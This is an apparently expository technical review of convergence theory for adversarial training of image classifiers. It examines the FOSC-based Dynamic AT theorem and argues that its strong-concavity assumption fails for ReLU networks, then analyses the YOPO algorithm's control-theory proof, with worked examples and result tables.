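Wang and colleagues proved that Dynamic AT brings the weights close to a stationary point of the robust loss if every attack passes a computable test and the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation. The current version of the proof is correct, but the concavity assumption is false for every ReLU network trained with cross-entropy. For other networks, the assumption implies that no attack can more than double the loss on an image. The algorithm also doesn't ensure that its attacks pass the test.

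### A stopping test for attacks

The loss that an attack reaches does not reveal how much higher the maximum is. Wang and colleagues therefore judge attacks by a different quantity, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, taken at the current perturbation $\delta$. FOSC is the largest gain that a linear approximation predicts anywhere in the ball:

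$$c(\delta)=\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \langle\delta'-\delta,\ g\rangle .$$

The attacker can choose each pixel of $\delta'$ separately, so the best choice is $\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(g)$, which makes $\langle\delta',g\rangle$ equal to $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. This gives a closed form:

$$c(\delta)=\epsilon\|g\|_1-\langle\delta,g\rangle=\sum_j|g_j|\,\big(\epsilon-\delta_j\operatorname{sign}(g_j)\big).$$

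A pixel adds nothing to FOSC if its gradient is zero or if it is already at the edge of the ball that its gradient points to. Otherwise it adds at most $2\epsilon|g_j|$. For example, with three pixels, $\epsilon=1$, $g=(2,-1,0.5)$ and $\delta=(1,-1,0)$, the first two pixels are already at the correct edges and the third adds 0.5, so FOSC is 0.5. Checking FOSC takes little extra computation because PGD computes $g$ for its next step anyway.

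If the loss is concave in the perturbation, FOSC also limits how far the attack is from the true maximum. A concave function lies below its linear approximation, so for a worst perturbation $\delta^*$

$$f(w,\delta^*)-f(w,\delta)\ \le\ \langle g,\ \delta^*-\delta\rangle\ \le\ c(\delta).$$

Without concavity, there is no such limit. In the one-unit example of Liang and colleagues, $\max(w\delta,0)^2$, the perturbation $\delta=0$ has a FOSC of zero even though it minimizes the loss.

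FOSC also depends on the size of the gradient. If a network's output hardly changes with the image, every perturbation has a low FOSC, including bad ones.

### The training schedule

Wang and colleagues first checked that FOSC tracks the strength of an attack. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, attacked the test images in the same way, and sorted the results by FOSC into 20 groups between 0 and 0.1. Groups with lower FOSC had higher loss and lower accuracy, and the relation was roughly linear. They also followed 20 individual images through the attack. FOSC fell towards zero on all of them, but the loss levelled off at very different values, so FOSC is easier to compare across images.

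They then measured FOSC during training and found it much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. They took this as a sign that the network overfits to strong attacks early on. Small input gradients early in training could produce the same pattern. A second experiment supports their view more directly, since replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs made the final network more robust.

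Dynamic AT turns this into a schedule that starts with weak attacks and strengthens them:

1. In epoch $t$, set the threshold to $c_t=\max\big(c_{\max}(1-t/T'),\,0\big)$, which falls linearly to zero by epoch $T'$.
2. Start each image in the batch at a random perturbation and take one PGD step.
3. Compute FOSC for each image. Stop perturbing those below the threshold and continue with the others, up to a limit on the number of steps.
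4. Update the weights at the resulting perturbations.

(The printed pseudocode has the inequality in step 3 the wrong way round, but the text and a comment in the code make the intention clear.)

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used $c_{\max}=0.5$, $T'=100$ and at most ten steps of size $\epsilon/4$. The threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50, 0.1 at epoch 80 and zero for the last 20 epochs. Almost no attack reaches exactly zero, so in those last epochs the algorithm is ordinary PGD training.

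The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent at $\epsilon=8/255$. "Curriculum" is an earlier method that raises the number of PGD steps during training. The last column gives accuracy under a 30-step attack that uses a different loss, the one devised by Carlini and Wagner.

| Network | Training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight-layer | PGD | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
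| Eight-layer | Curriculum | 72.40 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| Eight-layer | Dynamic AT | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| Wide residual | PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wide residual | Curriculum | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| Wide residual | Dynamic AT | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

Dynamic AT gains two to three points over PGD training under the PGD attack, but less than one point under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Dynamic AT reports no variation between runs, so gains of less than a point may be noise. On MNIST, the gain under 20-step PGD is also small, from 90.62% to 91.27%.

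Wang and colleagues also attacked the eight-layer networks with perturbations made for another network. Under 20-step PGD, the network trained with Dynamic AT had 72.02% accuracy, compared with 65.60% for the one trained with PGD. Both figures are within one percentage point of each network's accuracy on unaltered images, so most of the difference comes from Dynamic AT's higher accuracy on those images.

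### The theorem and its proof

The theorem makes three assumptions about the loss $f(w,\delta)$:

- **Smoothness.** The weight gradient changes at most $L_{ww}$ times as much as the weights and $L_{w\delta}$ times as much as the perturbation. The perturbation gradient changes at most $L_{\delta w}$ times as much as the weights.
- **Strong concavity.** For every training image, the loss is $\mu$-strongly concave in the perturbation throughout the ball.
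- **Bounded variance.** The batch gradient at the exact worst perturbations has variance at most $\sigma^2$.

Suppose that every attack reaches a FOSC of at most $c$. With $K\ge L\Delta/\sigma^2$ updates of step size $\sqrt{\Delta/(KL\sigma^2)}$, the weights satisfy the bound quoted earlier, where $L$ is the smoothness constant of the robust loss:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\Phi(w_k)\|^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{K}}+\frac{2L_{w\delta}^2\,c}{\mu},\qquad L=L_{ww}+\frac{L_{w\delta}L_{\delta w}}{\mu}.$$

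As before, $\Delta$ is the most that the robust loss can fall. The result stated here is the corrected version. Wang and colleagues thank a reader, Jiaojiao Fan, for finding a bug in the original proof.

The key step shows that an attack with a low FOSC is close to the worst perturbation. Let $\delta^*$ be the worst perturbation and $\hat\delta$ the one that the attack found. Strong concavity applies in both directions:

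$$f(w,\delta^*)\le f(w,\hat\delta)+\langle\nabla_\delta f(w,\hat\delta),\,\delta^*-\hat\delta\rangle-\frac\mu2\|\delta^*-\hat\delta\|^2,$$

$$f(w,\hat\delta)\le f(w,\delta^*)+\langle\nabla_\delta f(w,\delta^*),\,\hat\delta-\delta^*\rangle-\frac\mu2\|\delta^*-\hat\delta\|^2 .$$

The first inner product is at most $c$, by the definition of FOSC. The second is at most zero, because no move within the ball can raise the loss to first order from its maximum. Adding the two lines cancels the losses and leaves

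$$\|\delta^*-\hat\delta\|^2\ \le\ \frac c\mu .$$

By smoothness, the weight gradient at $\hat\delta$ is then within $L_{w\delta}\sqrt{c/\mu}$ of the gradient of the robust loss.

A similar argument with two sets of weights shows that the worst perturbation moves at most $L_{\delta w}/\mu$ times as far as the weights. The robust loss is therefore smooth, with the constant $L$ given above. From there the proof is the standard one for stochastic gradient descent with an inexact gradient. Each update of size $\eta$ changes the robust loss, on average, by at most

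$$-\frac\eta2\|\nabla\Phi(w_k)\|^2+\eta\,\frac{L_{w\delta}^2c}{\mu}+L\eta^2\sigma^2 .$$

Summing over $K$ updates and inserting the step size gives the theorem.

Nobody knows the constants for a real network, but illustrative values show how the two terms compare. Let $L_{ww}=10$, $L_{w\delta}=L_{\delta w}=1$, $\mu=0.1$, $\sigma=1$ and $\Delta=2.3$, so that $L=20$. Training for 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 takes about 47,000 updates, which makes the first term 0.13. The error floor is $20c$:

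| FOSC of the attacks | Error floor |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0.00025 | 0.005 |

A FOSC of 0.00025 and about 29 million updates (75,000 epochs) would be enough to bring the whole bound down to 0.01, which corresponds to a gradient norm of 0.1.

Plain concavity would give a guarantee for the Moreau envelope. If the loss is concave, an attack with a FOSC of $c$ reaches a loss within $c$ of the maximum, which is the condition in Jin and colleagues' theorem on nearly perfect attacks. If the weight gradients are also bounded, the bound on the squared envelope gradient falls to $4L_{ww}c$, which does not depend on $\mu$.

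### Does the algorithm meet the theorem's condition?

The theorem assumes that every attack reaches a FOSC of at most $c$, but the algorithm stops each attack after ten steps even if it hasn't reached that value. Wang and colleagues plotted the distribution of FOSC late in training and describe the density near zero as over 40% for Dynamic AT and under 30% for PGD training. If these figures are shares of the training images, more than half of Dynamic AT's attacks may have ended well above the threshold of zero.

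More steps would not always bring the FOSC down to the threshold, because PGD moves each pixel by a fixed amount. For example, the one-pixel loss $f(\delta)=-\frac12\delta^2$ with $|\delta|\le1$ is strongly concave with $\mu=1$. With a step size of ¼ and a start at 0.1, the attack jumps between 0.1 and −0.15 forever. Its FOSC alternates between 0.11 and 0.17, so it never reaches a threshold below 0.11. Wang and colleagues warn that extra steps can overshoot. A shrinking step size would solve the problem in this example.

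The schedule does not fit the theorem well either. The theorem uses a single $c$ for the whole run, which would have to be 0.5, the schedule's starting threshold. But the proof treats each update separately, so the average FOSC over images and updates can replace $c$. If every attack just met its threshold, that average would be about 0.21 for the CIFAR-10 schedule.

Even so, weak attacks early in training only raise the bound. A run with strong attacks throughout would have a lower floor, so the support for the schedule comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

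The proof depends on the FOSC that the attacks reach, not on the schedule. Ordinary PGD training would have the same guarantee under the same assumptions if its attacks reached the same FOSC. Kim and Seo credit Dynamic AT with a stationary-point guarantee but deny one to PGD training, a difference that comes from which method Wang and colleagues chose to analyse. Wang and colleagues trained both methods with momentum, weight decay and a step size that they cut twice, so both methods' weight updates differ from the theorem's in the same way.

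### Strong concavity in ReLU networks

The proof assumes that the inner problem is strongly concave, although Wang and colleagues describe it as "typically nonconcave" in their introduction. The proof also requires this assumption to hold with the same $\mu$ at all the weights that training visits.

The assumption fails when the weights of the last layer are all zero. The network's output then does not depend on the image, so the loss is constant in the perturbation and has no downward curvature. Training can get stuck at similar points. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) describes ReLU networks in which a whole layer outputs zero for every training image. The later layers then give a constant output, and no gradient reaches the earlier ones. The paper reports that this usually happens with narrow networks and large $\epsilon$.

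For a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, strong concavity fails at all weights. Within one linear region, the score of each class changes at a constant rate along any direction $v$. Call this rate $s_j$ for class $j$, and let $p_j$ be the probability that the network gives the class. The second derivative of the loss along $v$ is then

$$\sum_jp_js_j^2-\Big(\sum_jp_js_j\Big)^2 .$$

This is the variance of the rates $s_j$ when class $j$ has probability $p_j$, so it cannot be negative. Strong concavity would require it to be at most $-\mu\|v\|^2$. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives the same formula in matrix form, following Singla and colleagues.

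*Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) proved that the loss of such networks has no downward curvature at almost every input. Every perturbation ball contains at least part of a linear region, and any two points in that part violate the assumption, however small $\mu$ is. With ten classes, the loss can curve in at most nine independent directions within a region. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the loss is exactly linear in at least 3,063 independent directions.

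Yao and colleagues call the attacker's problem "saddle-free", which makes it sound easier than it is. The attacker wants a maximum, and upward curvature makes one harder to find, because a convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner and a cube with 3,072 dimensions has $2^{3072}$ corners.

### A test for any network

Concavity across the whole ball has a consequence that is easy to test for any network. The test does not rely on the argument about linear regions, which may seem like a technicality because many small convex pieces can together follow a concave curve, and smooth units such as tanh allow downward curvature.

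If $\delta$ is an allowed perturbation, so is $-\delta$, and the unaltered image lies halfway between them. For a concave loss, the value at the midpoint is at least the average of the values at the ends. Cross-entropy is never negative, so

$$f(w,\delta)\ \le\ 2f(w,0)-f(w,-\delta)\ \le\ 2f(w,0).$$

An attack could therefore at most double the loss on any image. A misclassified image has a loss of at least $\ln2\approx0.69$, because the network gives the right class a probability of at most one half. If the network gave the right class a probability above 71% on the unaltered image, its loss there would be less than half of $\ln2$, so no perturbation in the ball could change the classification.

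Experiments by Yao and colleagues contradict this for ordinary training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with eight different batch sizes until the training loss was 0.001 or lower. If the loss were concave, the average loss on perturbed training images would be at most 0.002, and the networks could misclassify at most 0.3% of those images. With FGSM perturbations of size 0.02, they actually misclassified 50% to 96% of the images.

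These networks were not adversarially trained. Adversarial training lowers the loss on perturbed images, so adversarially trained networks may violate the condition less often. Still, the attacks in Cevher's slides reached losses "much larger than the clean loss", while concavity would limit them to at most twice the clean loss.

Strong concavity is even more restrictive. At a corner of the CIFAR-10 ball with $\epsilon=8/255$, the squared length of the perturbation is 3.02. Applying the midpoint argument to two opposite corners gives

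$$f(w,0)\ \ge\ \frac\mu2\cdot3.02\ \approx\ 1.5\,\mu .$$

The theorem requires the loss on every unaltered training image to stay above $1.5\mu$ throughout training, so its guarantee weakens as training lowers that loss. Once the network assigns 99% probability to the right class on even one training image, $\mu$ can be at most about 0.0067, and the theorem's error floor is at least $300\,L_{w\delta}^2c$.

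Strong concavity also implies a unique worst perturbation, and attacks with a FOSC of at most $c$ must end within $2\sqrt{c/\mu}$ of each other. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks from different starting points end about as far apart as random points in the ball. On CIFAR-10 that distance is about 1.42. If attacks with a FOSC of $c$ end a distance $d$ apart, $\mu$ can be at most $4c/d^2$, so the error floor satisfies

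$$\frac{2L_{w\delta}^2c}{\mu}\ \ge\ \frac{L_{w\delta}^2d^2}{2}\ \approx\ L_{w\delta}^2 .$$

This limit doesn't depend on $c$, so more precise attacks cannot lower the floor below it as long as they keep ending in different places. The same proof applied to training on unaltered images gives a floor of about $6L_{w\delta}^2$, so the attacks improve the theorem's floor by at most a factor of six.

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) also states that the inner problem is not strongly concave in practice. The paper notes that strong concavity would make the robust loss smooth, and a standard bound on the gap between training and test performance would then apply. The robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks often falls on test images while it is still rising on training images. This is weaker evidence against the assumption,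 because the bound's constants are unknown and a large gap may still satisfy the bound.

### The authors' defence

Wang and colleagues write that strong concavity "can be verified" through the link between robust optimisation and distributionally robust optimisation, in which the adversary alters the distribution of the data instead of each image separately. They cite Sinha and colleagues, whose method, WRM, subtracts a quadratic penalty from the loss. If the original loss is smooth and the penalty is large enough, the penalised loss is strongly concave.

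But this is a property of the penalised loss, and Dynamic AT does not use a penalty. A penalty can change both a function's curvature and where its maximum is, so concavity of the penalised loss does not imply concavity of the original. For example, $\delta^2$ on $[-1,1]$ is convex, with maxima at 1 and −1, but subtracting $2\delta^2$ gives $-\delta^2$, which is strongly concave with its maximum at 0.

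The Dynamic AT paper supports its smoothness assumption by citing proofs that the loss of very wide ReLU networks is "semi-smooth". Xiao and colleagues justify their smoothness assumption the same way. Semi-smoothness limits how much the loss can depart from its linear approximation when the weights change, with an extra error term, and the proofs cover weights near a random starting point. It does not limit how much the weight gradient changes with the perturbation or how much the perturbation gradient changes with the weights, and the theorem needs both limits. It also provides no evidence of concavity.

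A more promising approach is to assume curvature only at the worst perturbation. In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) consider a local maximum strictly inside the ball, where the loss curves downward by at least $\mu$ in every direction. If the loss is smooth enough, a small change in the weights moves this maximum by at most $L_{w\delta}/\mu$ times the size of the change. The loss at the maximum is then locally smooth in the weights.

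This local condition is far weaker than the one Wang and colleagues use, but it doesn't support their theorem. As the weights change, the maximum can reach the edge of the ball, or another local maximum can overtake it. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also point out that making the loss flatter in the input, which is a goal of robust training, can reduce $\mu$. This increases the smoothness constant, which makes training slower to converge and less stable.

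The pixel-wise ball causes trouble even for a linear classifier. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 and let the score be $\langle w,x\rangle$. The worst perturbation is $-y\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$, and the robust loss for one image is

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-y\langle w,x\rangle+\epsilon\|w\|_1\big)\Big).$$

When a weight goes from 0.001 to −0.001, the perturbation of its pixel jumps from one edge of the ball to the other. The robust loss therefore has a kink wherever a weight is zero. With a Euclidean ball, the worst perturbation changes smoothly with the weights, and the only kink is where all the weights are zero.

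### What remains without strong concavity

Liu and colleagues keep the smoothness assumptions on the weight gradient but drop concavity. If $L_{w\delta}$ measures the perturbation by its largest pixel change, gradients of the robust loss at two sets of weights satisfy

$$\|\nabla\Phi(w_1)-\nabla\Phi(w_2)\|\ \le\ L_{ww}\|w_1-w_2\|+2\epsilon L_{w\delta}.$$

The last term does not vanish as the weights approach each other, so the bound allows a jump. Kanai and colleagues object that such an upper bound doesn't prove that the robust loss has jumps, because the worst perturbation might still move continuously. Their objection is logically correct, but the linear classifier shows that jumps do occur.

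With exact attacks and a constant step size that shrinks with the length of the run, Liu and colleagues bound how often large gradients occur. For a long enough run and any $\gamma\ge2$,

$$P\big(\|\nabla\Phi(w_k)\|>\gamma\epsilon L_{w\delta}\big)\ <\ \frac{4}{\gamma^2-2\gamma+4}.$$

At $\gamma=2$ the right-hand side is 1, which is uninformative. At $\gamma=4$ it is one third, and at $\gamma=10$ it is about 5%. They conclude that convergence to a stationary point is not guaranteed.

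Ordinary training has a better guarantee on the size of the robust-loss gradient. By the small-ball argument, this gradient is at most $\epsilon L_{w\delta}$ at a stationary point of the clean loss, while the theorem of Liu and colleagues guarantees nothing below $2\epsilon L_{w\delta}$. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) repeats the finding that gradients do not vanish. For a loss with kinks, such as $|w|$, this depends partly on which gradient is measured, because the gradient of the Moreau envelope can still vanish.

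Liu and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and recorded the batch gradient over the last 2,000 updates. The gradient was almost zero at the end of ordinary training but stayed larger with adversarial training, where it grew as $\epsilon$ increased from 2/255 to 8/255. Kinks could explain this, but so could noise from the random choice of batches, since a batch gradient can be large even where the full gradient is zero.

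### Is the variance bounded?

In the theorem of Wang and colleagues, $\sigma$ represents the noise from random batches. In *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022) estimated the length and variance of single-image gradients during 100 epochs of ordinary and adversarial training. They used an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and an eight-layer network on SVHN, with ten-step PGD. Both quantities were notably higher in adversarial training.

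After the step size was cut from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 75, the length and variance of the gradients dropped in ordinary training, as one would expect near a minimum. In adversarial training, the gradients grew longer and their variance rose sharply.

This does not refute the assumption, because any finite run has some largest variance. But $\sigma$ has to cover the noisiest part of the run, so an estimate from early training would be too low. If the variance is four times as large, it takes four times as many updates to keep the first term at the same value. The measured variance also comes from PGD's perturbations, whereas the theorem's $\sigma$ refers to the exact worst-case perturbations, which nobody can compute for these networks.

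Dabouei and colleagues propose shortening every single-image gradient longer than $\alpha$ to length $\alpha$, which keeps the variance below $4\alpha^2$. They prove a convergence bound of order $\alpha$ that does not depend on the original variance. However, the shortened gradients no longer average to the true gradient. For example, if three images have gradients of 10, −4 and −4 with respect to one weight, the average is 0.67, so descent should lower the weight. With $\alpha=5$, the gradients become 5, −4 and −4, which average −1, so the update raises the weight instead.

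## What is proved about You Only Propagate Once?

*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the YOPO algorithm without a convergence proof. A year later, Seidman and colleagues proved convergence for losses that are smooth and strongly concave in the perturbation, but their theorem covers a version of the algorithm that would lose YOPO's savings in computation. A short argument closes two of the gaps between the theorem and the algorithm, though it still needs the concavity assumption.

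### The network as a control system

Control theory studies how to steer a system, such as a rocket in flight, through a sequence of states using inputs called controls. A neural network fits this description if each layer is a time step and the weights are the controls. Liu, Chen and Theodorou (2025), in *Optimal Control Theoretic Neural Optimizer*, use the same correspondence to design training methods for ordinary networks.

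Let $f_t$ be layer $t$, with weights $w_t$ and input $x_t$. The perturbed image passes through $T$ layers:

$$x_1=f_0(x+\delta,\,w_0),\qquad x_{t+1}=f_t(x_t,\,w_t)\quad\text{for } t=1,\dots,T-1 .$$

The loss depends on the final state $x_T$. Its gradient with respect to an intermediate state is the costate, $p_t=\partial\ell/\partial x_t$. Backpropagation computes the costates from the last layer to the first:

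$$p_T=\nabla\ell(x_T),\qquad p_t=\Big(\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}p_{t+1}.$$

The perturbation enters only at the first layer, so the attacker's gradient has two factors:

$$\nabla_\delta\ell=\Big(\frac{\partial f_0}{\partial x}(x+\delta,w_0)\Big)^{\!\top}p_1 .$$

Computing $p_1$ takes a full forward and backward pass. The other factor involves one layer and costs very little. YOPO therefore computes $p_1$ once and uses it for several attack steps. The version called YOPO-$m$-$n$ works as follows:

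1. Run a full forward and backward pass at the current perturbation to get $p_1$.
2. Hold $p_1$ fixed and take $n$ cheap steps, recomputing only the first layer's derivative:
$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \Pi\Big(\delta+\alpha\Big(\frac{\partial f_0}{\partial x}(x+\delta,w_0)\Big)^{\!\top}p_1\Big).$$
3. Repeat both steps until there have been $m$ rounds, each starting where the last one ended.
4. Add up the weight gradients at the perturbations from all $m$ rounds, and update the weights once.

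YOPO's attack takes $mn$ steps but needs only about $m$ full passes, whereas PGD needs one for every step. These passes also supply the weight gradients, which PGD training uses only at the final perturbation. With $n=1$, YOPO is almost the same as Free AT, but it updates the weights only at the end of the batch.

### Accuracy and training time

Zhang and colleagues trained a wide 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$ and attacked it with 20-step PGD. The number after "PGD" is the number of attack steps in training.

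| Training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.03% | 0.00% | 233 |
| PGD-3 | 90.07% | 39.18% | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free AT, $m=8$ | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 matched ten-step PGD in less than a fifth of the time. But the PGD runs lasted 105 epochs and the YOPO runs 40, so most of the saving comes from shorter training. Each epoch took 11.9 minutes with YOPO-5-3 and 25.8 with ten-step PGD, which is about 2.2 times as long. Zhang and colleagues say that 40 epochs is much longer than YOPO needs to converge, and they suggest that it learns faster because every pass contributes to the weight update. They don't report PGD results after 40 epochs, which would have separated the two effects.

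On MNIST, YOPO-5-10 reached 96.27% accuracy under a 40-step attack, close to the 96.56% of 40-step PGD training. Ten-step PGD training reached only 77.00%, so cutting the number of attack steps in PGD training would not have worked on its own.

The CIFAR-10 results have a simpler explanation than the control theory suggests. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, point out that the first layer in YOPO's original code is a convolution, which is linear. Its derivative is the same at every perturbation, so the $n$ first-layer steps in a round all add the same vector. Even with each pixel clipped to the ball, the round amounts to one step that is $n$ times as long. With the step size of 2/255 that Zhang and colleagues used, YOPO-5-3 is a five-step attack with steps of 6/255, and YOPO-3-5 is a three-step attack with steps of 10/255, which is more than the ball's radius.

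Zhu and colleagues treated everything up to the end of the first Transformer block as the "first layer" of a language model, so that the first-layer steps would differ from one another. They compared two and three of these steps per pass on three language tasks, shortening the steps to keep the total movement the same. With two and three steps respectively, the scores were 87.05 and 87.05 on the first task, 70.40 and 69.91 on the second, and 90.44 and 90.69 on the third. None of the differences exceeds the spread between runs. Their own method, which takes no extra first-layer steps, scored higher on all three tasks. These scores measure performance on ordinary text, so they are only indirect evidence about robustness.

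### The maximum principle is not a convergence proof

The theorem in the YOPO paper is a version of Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical result giving conditions that an optimal control must satisfy. For adversarial training, it requires the worst perturbation to maximise $p_1\cdot f_0(x+\delta,w_0)$ over the ball, with $p_1$ held at its value at the solution. YOPO's low-compute steps are meant to do this maximisation. But the principle only describes a solution and doesn't show that an algorithm will reach one. *A minimax optimal control approach for robust neural ODEs* (Cipriani, Scagliotti and Wöhrer, 2023) derives conditions for networks whose layers form a continuum, and these have the same limitation.

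For a nonlinear first layer, the condition on the perturbation can even be false. Suppose the first layer maps a one-pixel perturbation $\delta$ to the pair $(a,b)=(\delta,\delta^2)$, and the rest of the network gives the loss $b-2a^2$. The loss is then $-\delta^2$, which is strongly concave and has its maximum at $\delta=0$. The costate there is $(0,1)$, so $p_1\cdot f_0$ equals $\delta^2$, which is smallest at zero, although the condition requires it to be largest there.

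The proof is flawed because it applies a lemma that requires the set of reachable first-layer outputs to be convex. Zhang and colleagues assume convexity for the outputs reachable by varying the weights, but not for those reachable by varying the perturbation. A linear first layer meets the requirement because it maps the perturbation ball to a convex set.

The example also shows what happens when a costate goes stale. At a starting point $\delta_0$ the costate is $(-4\delta_0,1)$. With this costate frozen, the attacker's gradient at $\delta$ is $2\delta-4\delta_0$, which is correct only at $\delta=\delta_0$. With a step size of ¼, one round of YOPO has the following effect:

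| Cheap steps per round | $\delta$ at the end of the round |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.5\,\delta_0$ |
| 2 | $-0.25\,\delta_0$ |
| 3 | $-1.375\,\delta_0$ |

Two low-compute steps bring the attack closer to the maximum than one does, but three move it farther away. If the ball is $[-1,1]$, the three-step attack ends up alternating between 1 and −1, where the loss is lowest.

### The proof of Seidman and colleagues

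A convergence proof has to bound the error caused by stale costates. Seidman and colleagues assume that each layer and its derivatives are Lipschitz continuous, that the loss is smooth in the weights and the perturbation, and that it is $\mu$-strongly concave in the perturbation. Their proof has three parts.

YOPO computes the costate at the start of each round and reuses it for $n$ inner steps. Each step has bounded length because the layers' derivatives and the costate are bounded, so after $s$ steps the perturbation has moved a distance of at most order $s$. The true costate changes at most in proportion to that distance, so the gradient YOPO uses is off by at most $Cs$ for some constant $C$. The last step uses a costate that is $n-1$ steps old, so no error in the round exceeds $C(n-1)$.

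**The attack.** Gradient ascent with these errors is an example of a first-order method with an inexact oracle, meaning a source of approximate values and gradients. Devolder (2013), in *Exactness, Inexactness and Stochasticity in First-Order Methods for Large-Scale Convex Optimization*, studied such methods for minimisation, which becomes maximisation if the sign changes. For a function $h$ to be minimised, the oracle returns a value $\tilde h(y)$ and a slope $\tilde g(y)$ such that, for every allowed $u$,

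$$\frac\mu2\|u-y\|^2\ \le\ h(u)-\tilde h(y)-\langle\tilde g(y),u-y\rangle\ \le\ \frac L2\|u-y\|^2+\xi .$$

With an exact oracle the slack $\xi$ is zero. A gradient that is off by at most $e$ gives a slack of order $e^2/\mu$. Devolder proved that after $k$ gradient steps of size $1/L$, the best point visited has a value within

$$\frac{LD^2}2\Big(1-\frac\mu L\Big)^k+\xi$$

of the optimum, where $D$ bounds the initial distance from the solution. The slack enters only once, however many steps the method takes. (In accelerated gradient methods, by contrast, errors can build up.) This is why the number of cheap steps per round affects the error but the number of rounds does not.

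Seidman and colleagues turn this into a bound $E(m,n)$ on the attacker's squared gradient at the best of the perturbations visited. For a smooth function without constraints, the squared gradient is at most $2L$ times the distance from the maximum value, so the bound has the form

$$E(m,n)=L^2D^2\Big(1-\frac\mu L\Big)^{mn+1}+A\,\frac L\mu\,C^2(n-1)^2,$$

where $A$ is a numerical constant. The first term falls with every attack step, cheap or not. The second comes from the stale costate and vanishes at $n=1$. (The paper has $D$ in place of $D^2$, but the derivation gives the square.)

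**The weights.** By strong concavity, a perturbation with a squared gradient of at most $E$ lies within $\sqrt E/\mu$ of an unconstrained maximiser. If $L$ also bounds how strongly the weight gradient reacts to the perturbation, the weight gradient is then off by at most $L\sqrt E/\mu$. The weight update is therefore gradient descent on the robust loss with an inexact gradient, and the earlier inequality for inexact gradients applies. With full gradients it gives

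$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\|\nabla\Phi(w_k)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2L_\Phi\Delta}K+\frac{L^2}{\mu^2}E(m,n),\qquad L_\Phi=L+\frac{L^2}\mu .$$

Theorem 5 of Seidman and colleagues has this form, with an error floor proportional to $E(m,n)$. The floor in the printed theorem has a factor of $L^2/\mu$, but a squared-gradient bound gives $L^2/\mu^2$.

### How many cheap steps are worthwhile?

The table shows how $E$ depends on the number of low-compute steps per pass, with $\mu=0.1$, $L=1$, $D=1$, $C=0.02$ and five full passes. The last column replaces $1-\mu/L$ with $1-\mu/(4L)$, because Devolder's way of converting a gradient error into slack halves $\mu$ and doubles $L$.

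| $n$ | Attack steps | First term of $E$ | $E(5,n)$ | $E(5,n)$ with the slower rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

At either rate, adding more low-compute steps per pass helps at first and then hurts. Three steps per pass work best here, and five work no better than two.

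Seidman and colleagues tested this prediction on MNIST by training for ten epochs with different numbers $n$ of first-layer steps per full pass, using either five or ten full passes per update. They present the results as support for their analysis, but the test is weak because a larger $n$ also lets the attack move further, and steps that are too long can do harm even when every costate is fresh.

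The original YOPO experiments also fit the prediction. YOPO-5-3 and YOPO-3-5 both take 15 attack steps, so they have the same first term of $E$, but YOPO-3-5 uses staler costates. With the constants above, $E$ is 0.25 for YOPO-5-3 and about 0.45 for YOPO-3-5. Under attack, YOPO-5-3 was 4.9 percentage points more accurate than YOPO-3-5 on the wide network and 6.5 points more accurate on an 18-layer network (44.72% against 38.18%). However, YOPO-5-3 also uses two more full passes per update, which alone could make it more accurate.

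Reusing a costate for several steps improves the bound only if $C$ is small. In the example, $C$ must be below about 0.07 for two steps per pass to give a better bound than one. But $C$ grows steeply with depth, because the bounds on the costate multiply the stretching factors of all the layers it passes through. If each of ten layers can double a distance, that product is 1,024. Even for five layers with all Lipschitz constants equal to 1, the formula of Seidman and colleagues gives $C=26$. With the other constants unchanged, the second term is then about 28,000 at $n=2$, while the first term can never exceed 1. The bound would be better with a fresh costate for every step, which means giving up YOPO's shortcut. Real costates may change far less than this worst case allows, but nobody has shown that they do.

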